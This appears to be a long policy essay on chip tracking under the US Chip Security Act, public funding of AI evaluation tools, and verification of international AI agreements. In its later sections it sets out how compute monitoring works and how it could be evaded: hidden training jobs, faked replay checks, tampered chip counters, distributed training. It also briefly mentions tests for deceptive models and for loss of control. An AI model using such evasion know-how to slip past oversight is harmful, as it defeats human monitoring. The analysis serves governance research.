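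In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that agencies explore using location features on advanced chips. By then the idea had support from both parties in Congress and from an administration that generally wanted to sell more American technology abroad.

### China's objection and a softer bill

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, a less powerful model designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American tracking proposals and American experts who had said that tracking and remote shutdown were mature technologies. Claims meant to persuade Congress had given Beijing a reason to distrust the chips, though it may have needed little convincing because it also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

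Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Its slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." (A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely.) The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes the slogan in *The Chip Security Act* and responds that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms.

Congressional staff had started softening the bill before China complained. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), dated 15 July, gave the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days and let companies use audits. Six weeks later, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) included a disclaimer about kill switches that was not in the original bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) went further and put a feasibility study before the requirement.

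| Version | What the chips need | Deadline for the requirement | Disabling smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Location verification | 180 days | Commerce must study ways to change how they work |
| August 2025 | Location verification, which can include audits or company certifications | One year | No kill switch required; the study is gone |
| June 2026 | Any mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been diverted | One year, with a feasibility study due after 210 days | No kill switch required |

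The disclaimer is weaker than the Action Fund suggests because it doesn't forbid a kill switch. It says only that nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require one. A foreign government that already suspected American chips would have little reason to be reassured.

### Nvidia's tracker

In December 2025, seven months after the bill, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Infobae, an Argentine news site relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, says Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country chips were in but would not say whether it could help against smuggling.

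According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a program on its servers that sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The program works on three generations of chips, but only the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can use it to prove their identity cryptographically. The tool became generally available in May 2026.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the decisive trigger was the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro on charges of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House committee on China presented the bill as a response to its own report on DeepSeek.

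The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill, arguing that its requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia, a member of the association, had announced its own tracking tool three months earlier.

Tracking chips may be cheap, but checking what the tracking finds is more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require ten more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each. Those staff would cost more in six months than IAPS thought the tracking system would cost over several years.

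Congress was also considering methods that needed no new technology. In May the Senate passed a separate bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In July senators added the Chip Security Act to their version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. This gave the Act a much better chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

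CSET published its study of chip tracking in September 2026. Infobae reports that the study found delay-based checks to be the cheapest method the bill allows. The bill also allows inspections and sworn statements by companies, among other methods. In early October, Nvidia still avoided the question of whether it could track smuggled chips, and it called the amount of smuggling insignificant.

### November 2026

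US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence that chips were diverted.

Foster then told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in private technical discussions that the company could meet the bill's requirements. They had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

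On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number smugglers are thought to have moved in two years. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

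Huang testified to a Senate committee on 3 December. Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this was the last approval the measure needed from congressional leaders, and that the measure had changed little in the negotiations. Congress still had to publish the final text and vote on it. After the hearing, Nvidia promoted its tracker, which it had introduced a year earlier, as a "new piece of technology".

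### Tool, law or scandal?

The scandal can't explain why Congress wanted chip tracking, because it came eight months after the unanimous committee vote and four months after the Senate's defence bill. But the scandal probably helped the bill survive. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a different chip bill from the defence package, but a year later the company was in a much weaker position. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes the new momentum both to the scandal and to the Democrats' victory in the November elections.

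The case that the law led to the tool is stronger. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence after the bill was introduced, made it generally available after the committee vote, and made it compulsory for some customers three days before Huang's Senate hearing. The company might have built the software anyway, since customers like to know how their chips are performing, but it is harder to think of a commercial reason to make them use it.

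But versions of the tool existed before Nvidia's product. The chips could already prove their identity, the timing method was well known, and a cheap design was public about a year before the bill. The bill's sponsors referred to this existing technology when they explained what they wanted. Based on the dates and the official reasons, the case that a tool influenced the bill is stronger here than for the EU's methane law.

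Chip tracking technology mainly influenced the form of the rule, because once the method existed, it was natural to ask for proof of where each chip was. The United States had wanted to keep advanced chips out of China since 2022, before either the IAPS estimate or the bill. Without a cheap way to track chips, Congress would probably still have acted against smuggling, perhaps with more inspectors, rewards for informers or bans on sales to more countries.

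The United States has moved to regulate rented computing, even though location checks can't show who is using a chip. The Commerce Department issued rules on remote access in November 2026, and another measure in the defence package aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. This suggests that lawmakers wanted to regulate more than location checks could monitor. The rules are still partly enforceable, because cloud companies can check their customers' identities.

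Tracking could also make the government less strict. Under the June 2026 text, the Commerce Department would consider whether it could relax export rules for countries where chips have security mechanisms. If American officials later cited tracking data when approving sales they had refused for fear of smuggling, that would be better evidence that tracking had changed their aims than anything in the bill so far.

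### Who gains from calling it feasible?

Nearly everyone who has made a claim about whether tracking works had something to gain from making it. The bill's sponsors needed colleagues to believe it would be easy to carry out. GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, signed a letter supporting the bill in June 2026, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which GeoComply had already co-written with ASF, predicts that location verification would become the main way to comply. GeoComply fits Voß and Simons's idea of an instrument constituency well, but its support came a year after the bill and so can't have inspired it.

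Nvidia had reasons not to say publicly that tracking worked. The bill requires only what is feasible, so a public admission would have made its requirement harder to avoid. It would also have made it harder for Nvidia to say that it didn't know where its chips went. Foster's account that Nvidia privately said tracking worked but kept silent in public is therefore believable, but it still rests on the word of a politician who wants the bill to pass.

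Nvidia's public position changed when the political pressure changed, not when the technology improved, which makes the industry's claim that tracking was infeasible harder to believe. After the scandal, Nvidia instead had an incentive to show that tracking worked, because a working tracker might persuade Congress that stricter rules were unnecessary.

Some of the disagreement is about how well tracking has to work. IAPS believed that software checks would deter most smugglers but that a determined government could probably evade them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, accepts that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. The association could be right that nobody has shown tracking to be reliable against the Chinese state, and Foster could be right that Nvidia can install an easier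 version now, which is what the original bill required.

Opponents also argue that a working tracker would do harm. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the tracking features could give attackers a way into the systems the chips run. This worry is reasonable because hackers have broken into American wiretapping systems, although a program that answers timing messages reveals much less than a system for listening to calls. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) complains that putting the measure in the defence bill has limited debate about such risks.

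### From finding a chip to switching it off

The Chip Security Act would create a monitoring tool without an intervention tool. If a check showed that a chip was in China, the Commerce Department could investigate and punish the exporter, but the chip would keep working.

Foster wants to go further. In May 2025 he already hoped to stop chips from starting up without a valid licence. He now plans to propose a law next year requiring every advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. He has acknowledged that this would be technically harder than tracking.

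Mistakes would also matter more under a licensing rule than under a tracking rule. Suppose a system checks 100,000 chips once a day and wrongly fails one check in 1,000. Someone would have to repeat 100 checks a day under a tracking rule, whereas a licensing rule could shut down 100 chips a day in data centres that had done nothing wrong. A fault in the licensing server could stop all 100,000. Foreign buyers would also have to trust the United States not to withdraw licences in a dispute, and China raised a similar concern about back doors.

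Congress has so far treated monitoring and intervention very differently. It kept the tracking requirement through every draft, though in a weaker form, but dropped the study of how to change smuggled chips within four months. Technical difficulty may be part of the reason, though the study would have been the obvious way to find out how difficult changing the chips was. Another part may be that Nvidia's customers and its competitors' salespeople would have noticed the study.

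A tracking law could still make licensing easier to propose, because a chip that can prove its identity to a server already has part of what a licence check needs. Support for licensing from colleagues who had backed only tracking would be better evidence of this effect than Foster's next bill, because he wanted both measures from the beginning.

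## How do governments pay for AI monitoring tools before requiring them?

Nvidia could build its chip tracker without public money because its customers had a use for the software. Many AI monitoring tools have no such market. An AI company will pay for software that finds faults in its own model, but it gains little from a test that lets a regulator find them. A government that wants such a test can pay researchers to develop it, build it in-house, promise to pay for a working version, or make companies pay for it.

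### Who loses money if the tool fails?

A government that gives a grant pays before anyone knows whether the idea works, so taxpayers lose the money if it doesn't. They also lose money if a government laboratory fails, though what its staff learn helps them judge other people's tools. With a prize or a *purchase commitment* (a promise to buy a product if it passes a set test), the developer spends its own money first. Governments can also require companies to hire auditors. Audit firms then develop tools at their own risk and recover the cost through their fees.

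| Method | Who loses the development cost if the tool fails | What the government must decide first | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Government | Which researchers to back | Britain's Alignment Project |
| Government laboratory | Government | What to build | Inspect, Britain's testing software |
| Prize or purchase commitment | Developer | What counts as success | Proposed American verification prizes |
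| Rule requiring audits | Audit firm | What auditors must check | Illinois's audits from 2027 |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool costs 20 to develop and private buyers would pay a total of 12 for it. Nobody will develop it, because the developer would lose 8. If the government promises to spend 10 on the tool once it passes a test, the developer can expect revenue of 22 and a profit of 2. If the tool fails, the government pays only for the test.

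That promise is enough only if the developer is nearly certain of success. It breaks even when

p(12 + c) = 20

where p is the chance that the tool passes and c is the amount the government promises to buy. With c at 10, p must be about 91 per cent. If the chance is only 50 per cent, the government has to promise 28. It would then pay 28 half the time, an average of 14. A grant would also have to be 14, because the developer could expect only 6 from private buyers. So a purchase commitment doesn't make a risky tool cheaper on average, but it puts the risk on the developer, who may know better than officials whether the idea will work. A university team might have no way to find 20 in advance.

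The government also has to write the test before the tool exists. This would be fairly easy for a device that must locate a chip to within 100 km, but much harder for a program meant to detect whether a model is deceiving its developer, because there is no agreed set of right answers to check the program against. And as with technology-forcing deadlines, developers have to believe that the government will do what it said.

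### Free software and research grants in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built one of the most widely used tools itself. Its software, Inspect, lets researchers set up repeatable, multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the answers and keep a detailed log. The institute released it in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it (Interoperable Europe, *Inspect UK government backed open source AI testing platform*).

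According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to the Inspect software, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, dropped its own system after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. A private supplier might have produced equally good software but would have had less reason to give it away.

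The AI Security Institute also pays outside researchers. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced seed grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI risks, so the total was at most £4 million. A larger fund, the Alignment Project, started in July 2025 with over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). It supports research on making AI systems act as people intend, and only some of that research will produce ways to monitor them.

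By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, or roughly £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their results.

Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), found that a research programme can become outdated before its money is spent. ARIA funds ambitious projects that may well fail. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to give numerical guarantees that an AI system is safe, and nine teams were working on methods and applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

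That June, ARIA offered £18 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025) for a single team to develop the programme's machine-learning component. It cancelled the competition before choosing anyone. ARIA (2025) reported in November that the programme's leader expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, and thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant.

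According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency replaced the plan by putting more effort into the mathematical tools, which it wants to release as open infrastructure, and turning its applied work mainly towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* suggests that organisations could use the tools to balance electricity grids or design clinical trials. Regulators might eventually ask for the same guarantees, but the programme does not depend on their doing so.

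ARIA could stop because it had not yet promised the £18 million to anyone. If it had made a purchase commitment, cancelling would have broken a promise to companies that had already spent money. To earn developers' trust, a government therefore has to give up some of its freedom to change course, which is awkward in a field where a plan can look outdated after five months.

### Tests for the EU's AI Office

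The European Union decided what it wanted to check before it had the tests. In 2024, Article 92 of the EU AI Act gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the power to evaluate a model itself or use independent experts.

The Commission then invited companies and research groups to bid for contracts worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six contracts each cover one kind of risk:

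- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- loss of human control
- harmful manipulation
- wider harms to society

The sixth lot in the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, pays for software and computing to test AI agents. The notice says the AI Office needs this help to carry out its enforcement tasks. The Commission is seeking new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Secrecy should make it harder for developers to train their models on the test questions, but it will also make it harder for outside researchers to spot a bad test.

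In February 2026 a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the contract on weapons. Over three years it will model how someone might misuse AI, write tests for those scenarios and assess advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group won the contract on harms to society. The Commission carries much of the scientific risk in such work, because a contractor can deliver a test on time and the test can still turn out to measure very little.

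The office's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff that July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can carry out its own evaluation (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

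### Has a regulator used a publicly funded tool?

Inspect is the closest example. In February 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, tested whether a model's hacking ability depended on the language of the instructions. Britain ran about 130,000 prompts through Inspect, and members used the same software to examine the logs. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists the European Commission as a contributor to the analysis. The review went faster than in an exercise three months earlier because members had agreed on a common tool.

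The AI Office took a larger part in the network's next exercise. It was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The analysis used HiBayES, another British government tool, which estimates how much each of the testers' choices affects a model's score.

A body that is now a regulator has therefore worked with tools that British taxpayers paid for, but the exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to enforce a rule. The AI Security Institute says other government institutions have adopted Inspect for their own work, but doesn't name them. By late 2026 there was apparently no public case of a regulator using a government-funded AI testing tool to enforce a law. That may change if the AI Office evaluates a model with the tests it has bought.

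The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made model evaluation one of its aims. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked public records for each of the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It found that agencies had completed 7 and partly carried out 54, and that work was continuing on 9. It could not confirm progress on the other 33.

The government's main testing body, CAISI, had published evaluations of several Chinese models, one of them jointly with Britain's institute. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies used the results when buying AI or protecting infrastructure. The largest research sum in its review went to a $400 million network of laboratories that scientists can control remotely, rather than to evaluations. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying $380 million of that. The NSF also funded places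 to try out AI in areas such as farming and transport, which may do more to help people use AI than to help them monitor it.

The closest American case is probably the classified hacking benchmark, which the government ordered for an actual policy, though a voluntary one.

### Making companies pay for their own regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that the public sector is unlikely to build the technology that AI regulation needs. They want governments to create a market for it. A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator.

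The private regulator could then set detailed requirements, monitor its customers and penalise violations. In Hadfield and Clark's example, a private regulator of banks builds its own machine-learning tools and requires the banks to let it sample their transactions automatically. Competing regulators would have a reason to develop cheaper and less disruptive tools. A successful regulator could seek licences in many countries and spread its development costs across them.

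A company choosing its own regulator might prefer a lenient one, so the government has to supervise the regulators and withdraw licences from those that fail. It can identify failing regulators by counting bad outcomes if those are common, but catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose one regulator's customers have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and another's have a 0.1 per cent chance. After ten years, the worse regulator still has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, and the better one about 99 per cent. The government could not tell them apart by results, so it would have to judge their methods, which would take some of the expertise it had hoped to buy.

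Hadfield and Clark accept that the model won't suit every situation. It fits fraud or illegal online content much better than the rare disasters that California's SB 53 addresses. Illinois's audit requirement uses part of the idea, but Hadfield and Clark's regulators would also write the requirements and punish violations.

### Fifty people and a prize for cheating

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations on managing AI systems that do AI research. A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately controlling the pace of such work. Six of the recommendations concern verification technology, which barely 50 people in the world work on, by IFP's count.

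Some of the tools, none of which is ready to use, would observe a data centre without reading its data. A meter could record how much power the chips draw, which gives clues about whether they are training a model or serving customers. A checker could rerun a small sample of the computations to see whether the results match what the company declared. An AI inspector that both sides trust could examine confidential records, report only whether the company had kept an agreement, and then erase its memory.

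IFP wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead a consortium that would set goals, give grants and find the hardware. Researchers need real machines to attack and break, but one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack over $3 million. IFP therefore asks companies to donate equipment for shared test sites. The consortium would later coordinate a pilot data centre in which all the parts work together. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would fund prototypes, and the NSF would fund the underlying science. IFP cites Project Vela as a precedent, which fits its argument well because Vela began four years before the 1963 treaty.

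The consortium would also run two kinds of prize, mostly with philanthropic money. For small, well-defined problems, it would pay whoever found a solution and offer no help beforehand. Those contestants would bear all the risk, which might be acceptable for a mathematical method but not for a device they have to test on a $3 million rack.

For the larger competition, sponsors would give each chosen team a research budget and a small cluster of chips. The teams would run real AI work and make mock agreements about how to use their chips. They could win money by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one. This would move some of the cost back to the sponsors, but it should test tools much harder than a demonstration by the tool's maker.

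IFP also repeats an earlier request for CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year and the authority to place staff inside AI companies. It does not yet ask the government to limit automated research. It argues that better verification would make more kinds of agreement possible, and that a government without verification tools might have to choose between doing nothing and taking a step as blunt as shutting down data centres.

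### Can research money replace a rule?

Research grants are politically easier than regulation because recipients are grateful to the government and companies rarely sue over grants to others. A government could therefore keep paying for better tests to avoid deciding what companies must do.

American policy gives some support to the worry that research can take the place of a rule. The administration whose plan promoted AI evaluation also set out to challenge state AI laws, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to do so. Britain, which built Inspect, still has no general AI law. Neither case proves that research took the place of a rule, since both governments had other reasons to avoid one. The history of scrubbers gives a stronger reason to doubt that funding is enough by itself, because few power plants installed them until a law followed the research.

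A government can regulate AI while it funds tests. The EU passed the AI Act, then paid for tests, then started asking companies for information. Supporters of research can reply that a rule without a usable test may end up as paperwork. That is a good reason to fund tests, but it doesn't justify postponing every rule until they are ready. IFP itself thinks the United States may be able to enforce domestic rules today through the threat of legal action, and that new technology is necessary mainly for agreements with other countries.

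Governments could make the substitution harder by saying in advance what they will do if the tool works. A grant announcement could, for example, commit the government to consult on a rule within a year of a successful trial. The government might still miss that deadline, as NHTSA missed its deadline for drunk-driving sensors, but everyone would at least know it had.

### Who chooses the test?

AI companies help to pay for several of these programmes. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. IFP's consortium would give industry a share of the leadership and rely on industry's hardware. When *Regulatory Markets* appeared, Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI, and Clark worked at Anthropic. Smaller suppliers have interests too. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the head of Amodo, a verification company in Sheffield,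 calls for British public investment in the field and admits to "talking our own book".

A company could influence a result without falsifying anything, just by choosing the test. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of hacking puzzles. One model solved about 68 per cent of the first set and 11 per cent of the second. In their main analysis, neither changing the instructions nor removing individual tools made a significant difference. If a law treated a score above 50 per cent as dangerous, the choice of puzzles would decide whether that model was covered.

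Governments still have good reasons to involve AI companies, which own the most capable models and much of the hardware. A tool that doesn't account for how these systems work may be useless. OpenAI's funding of the Alignment Project doesn't let it write a regulator's tests. Academic researchers make up most of the project's advisory board, and the grants support many competing approaches. Company funding is likely to influence the research more subtly, for example if researchers avoid questions that might embarrass a future funder.

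Paying for private tests, as the EU does, gives AI companies less say but depends on a few specialist suppliers. SecureBio (2026), a member of FAR.AI's group, is writing biological tests for the AI Office after winning an earlier contract from CAISI. Using the same supplier lets two governments share the cost of scarce expertise, but both may also inherit the supplier's mistakes, which few outsiders could notice if both governments keep the questions secret. Governments could partly fix this by publishing the software that runs a test, as Britain did with Inspect, and letting a rival team review the secret questions.

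## Does the difficulty of checking compliance hold back international AI agreements?

In mid-September 2026, shortly before Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington, President Trump's adviser David Sacks argued against an agreement with China to slow AI development. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that he contrasted AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War and said it would be impossible to tell whether China was keeping its promises. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News.

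Sacks is mostly right about a strict limit on training, because the tools to check whether a government determined to evade it is complying don't exist yet. Looser agreements would be easier to check, though. The reasons Trump himself has given for rejecting a slowdown have little to do with verification.

### What would inspectors need to find out?

The difficulty of checking compliance is clearest for a limit on training, though an agreement could also cover safety tests or military uses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that this would involve governments moving all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, making sure that new chips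 went only to those sites, and letting other countries confirm that they had done so.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides compliance checking into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres do what their owners claim, and that nobody is using large numbers of chips without declaring it.

At a declared site, inspectors need to know which model, data and code the owner used, so that they can run the required tests on the right model. Otherwise the owner could submit a harmless model for testing and release a different one. The owner could also fail to declare a computing job, so inspectors have to account for all the computing the site does.

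Chips at undeclared sites are harder to deal with. Barnett expects governments to find new chips, which come from a handful of factories, much easier to track than chips already sold. Smuggled chips often have no paper trail, and governments may refuse to let foreigners into military data centres. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. An estimated 450,000 or more chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which could have supplied at least four projects using 100,000 chips each.

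Satellites can detect the heat from a large hidden data centre, but a government could spread the work over many small sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. The largest Llama 3.1 model is about 40 times that size, and nobody knows whether the method can scale to the most advanced models.

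Inspectors would find it much harder to check compliance after someone had trained a dangerous model. According to Barnett, a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Because the weights fit on a single drive, a government would also struggle to prove that it hadn't kept a copy.

### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues describe six methods for checking projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

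| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of its work | Reveals the most about how owners use the chips | A country may not trust a rival's chips |
| Network taps | A device intercepts the data that chips send each other | Owners could add it to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
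| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare a site's power use with its declared work, and repeat some of that work | Owners could add them to existing chips | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
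| Intelligence agencies | Each country spies on the other | Needs no permission | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each of the six methods could eventually work alone, and that together they would make up for one another's weaknesses. If each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation in a given year (an invented figure), the three that rely on people and spies would together have about a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³), and all six about 88 per cent. This calculation optimistically assumes that the methods fail independently. A government that staffed a secret project with its most loyal people, for example, would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

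Violations are also harder to detect when fewer people know about them. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, one known to 200 people has about an 87 per cent chance of being reported, compared with 18 per cent for one known to 20. AI companies already use their models for a growing share of research, so a secret project may need fewer and fewer people. Barnett warns that automated research would also make interviews with human researchers about their work much less useful.

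### Measuring power and repeating the work

Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A power meter can show that a site's chips are busy, but a climate simulation might produce similar readings. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

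Combining power use with network traffic and other readings shows more clearly what a computing centre is doing. In one set of experiments, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the data came from ordinary computing centres, and nobody has systematically tested the method on owners who try to disguise their work.

A power meter can also help limit how much work a site could have hidden. Suppose a site's power use implies that it performed 10²⁶ operations in a year, and its declared jobs account for all of them. If that estimate could be off by 10 per cent, the owner might still have hidden a job of 10²⁵ operations, the size of the EU's threshold.

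Inspectors could check a declared job by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it uses next. Inspectors choose some of these stretches at random, start from the saved weights and train on the same data to see whether they get the next saved version. If the developer has faked 5 per cent of the stretches, the chance that n checks find at least one is

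1 − 0.95ⁿ

which reaches 95 per cent after 59 checks. For a job with 10,000 stretches, inspectors would have to repeat only about 0.6 per cent of the work.

But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors have to allow small discrepancies, which a cheat might exploit. A developer might also design data or code to pass the check. Both sides would need a computer that neither could tamper with, and the developer would want to be sure that inspectors couldn't copy its weights. Even then, repeating the declared work can't reveal a job the developer never declared, so inspectors would still need the power meters or network taps.

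### The tools that treaties need most

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcement. Some have versions in more than one category.

| Readiness | Especially useful for a treaty | More useful for other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspections, rough power monitoring | Cloud companies' records, export controls |
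| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries | Checks on cloud customers' identities |
| Needs research and development | Counters inside chips, proof of training, sealed monitoring processors, off-switches | Remotely disabling exported chips |
| Speculative | Joint approval, where a training run starts only if several governments sign | Limits on connections between chips |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. A counter inside each chip, for example, could measure training compute directly, which would remove the need to estimate it from power use or trust the developer's figure. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them through the chip's software.

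One proposal would scatter 10,000 security circuits across an AI chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent, so there is room for them. But nobody has built the chip or tested whether it resists physical attack.

Ansari cites an earlier estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use after another 4 years. If work had started when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026, the mechanisms would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. Governments' leverage over chip manufacturing depends on a few companies dominating the industry, and Ansari thinks this leverage could weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. AI might speed up the design work, but companies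 would still have to make the chips and replace the old ones.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The ratings also don't show that every agreement has to wait. Inspections and power meters could already help check a limit that covered only very large data centres, though they would miss smaller violations. Sacks's claim that "we can't verify" is much stronger against a precise limit on training than against a rough one.

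Ansari also argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. A government laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Inspectors would need only a good chance of finding evidence of tampering, which is roughly how international nuclear inspections work. A greater danger is that someone could build a weakness into every chip at the factory. China already suspects American chips of containing back doors, so it might not accept an American design as neutral.

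Until mechanisms for checking compliance exist, Ansari wants governments to fund research instead of passing rules that depend on them. The 1970 car emission limits suggest that a demanding rule can sometimes lead to a new tool, but Congress could fine carmakers that missed the deadline, and no authority could do the same to the United States or China.

### Should governments build the tools before deciding whether to use them?

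Barnett says governments may one day decide that AI is too dangerous to develop further, but by then they may have lost the ability to stop it. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways this could happen. It rates five as almost impossible for governments to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and the discovery of more efficient training methods. Six would be difficult to reverse. The other four are reversible, including a refusal by governments to accept international verification.

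Barnett worries about delay because AI training is becoming more efficient. *The Closing Window* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. At the fastest, it would need about three chips in two years. Monitoring large data centres would by then have little effect on who could train such a model.

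If Barnett is right, governments should pay for monitoring tools before they want the rule those tools would enforce. This would preserve the option of a rule but might also affect what governments want. Officials with a working system for monitoring data centres would find it easier to propose a limit, as Barnett presumably hopes. Preparing for a limit could also make it harder to enforce, since governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, as Barnett warns.

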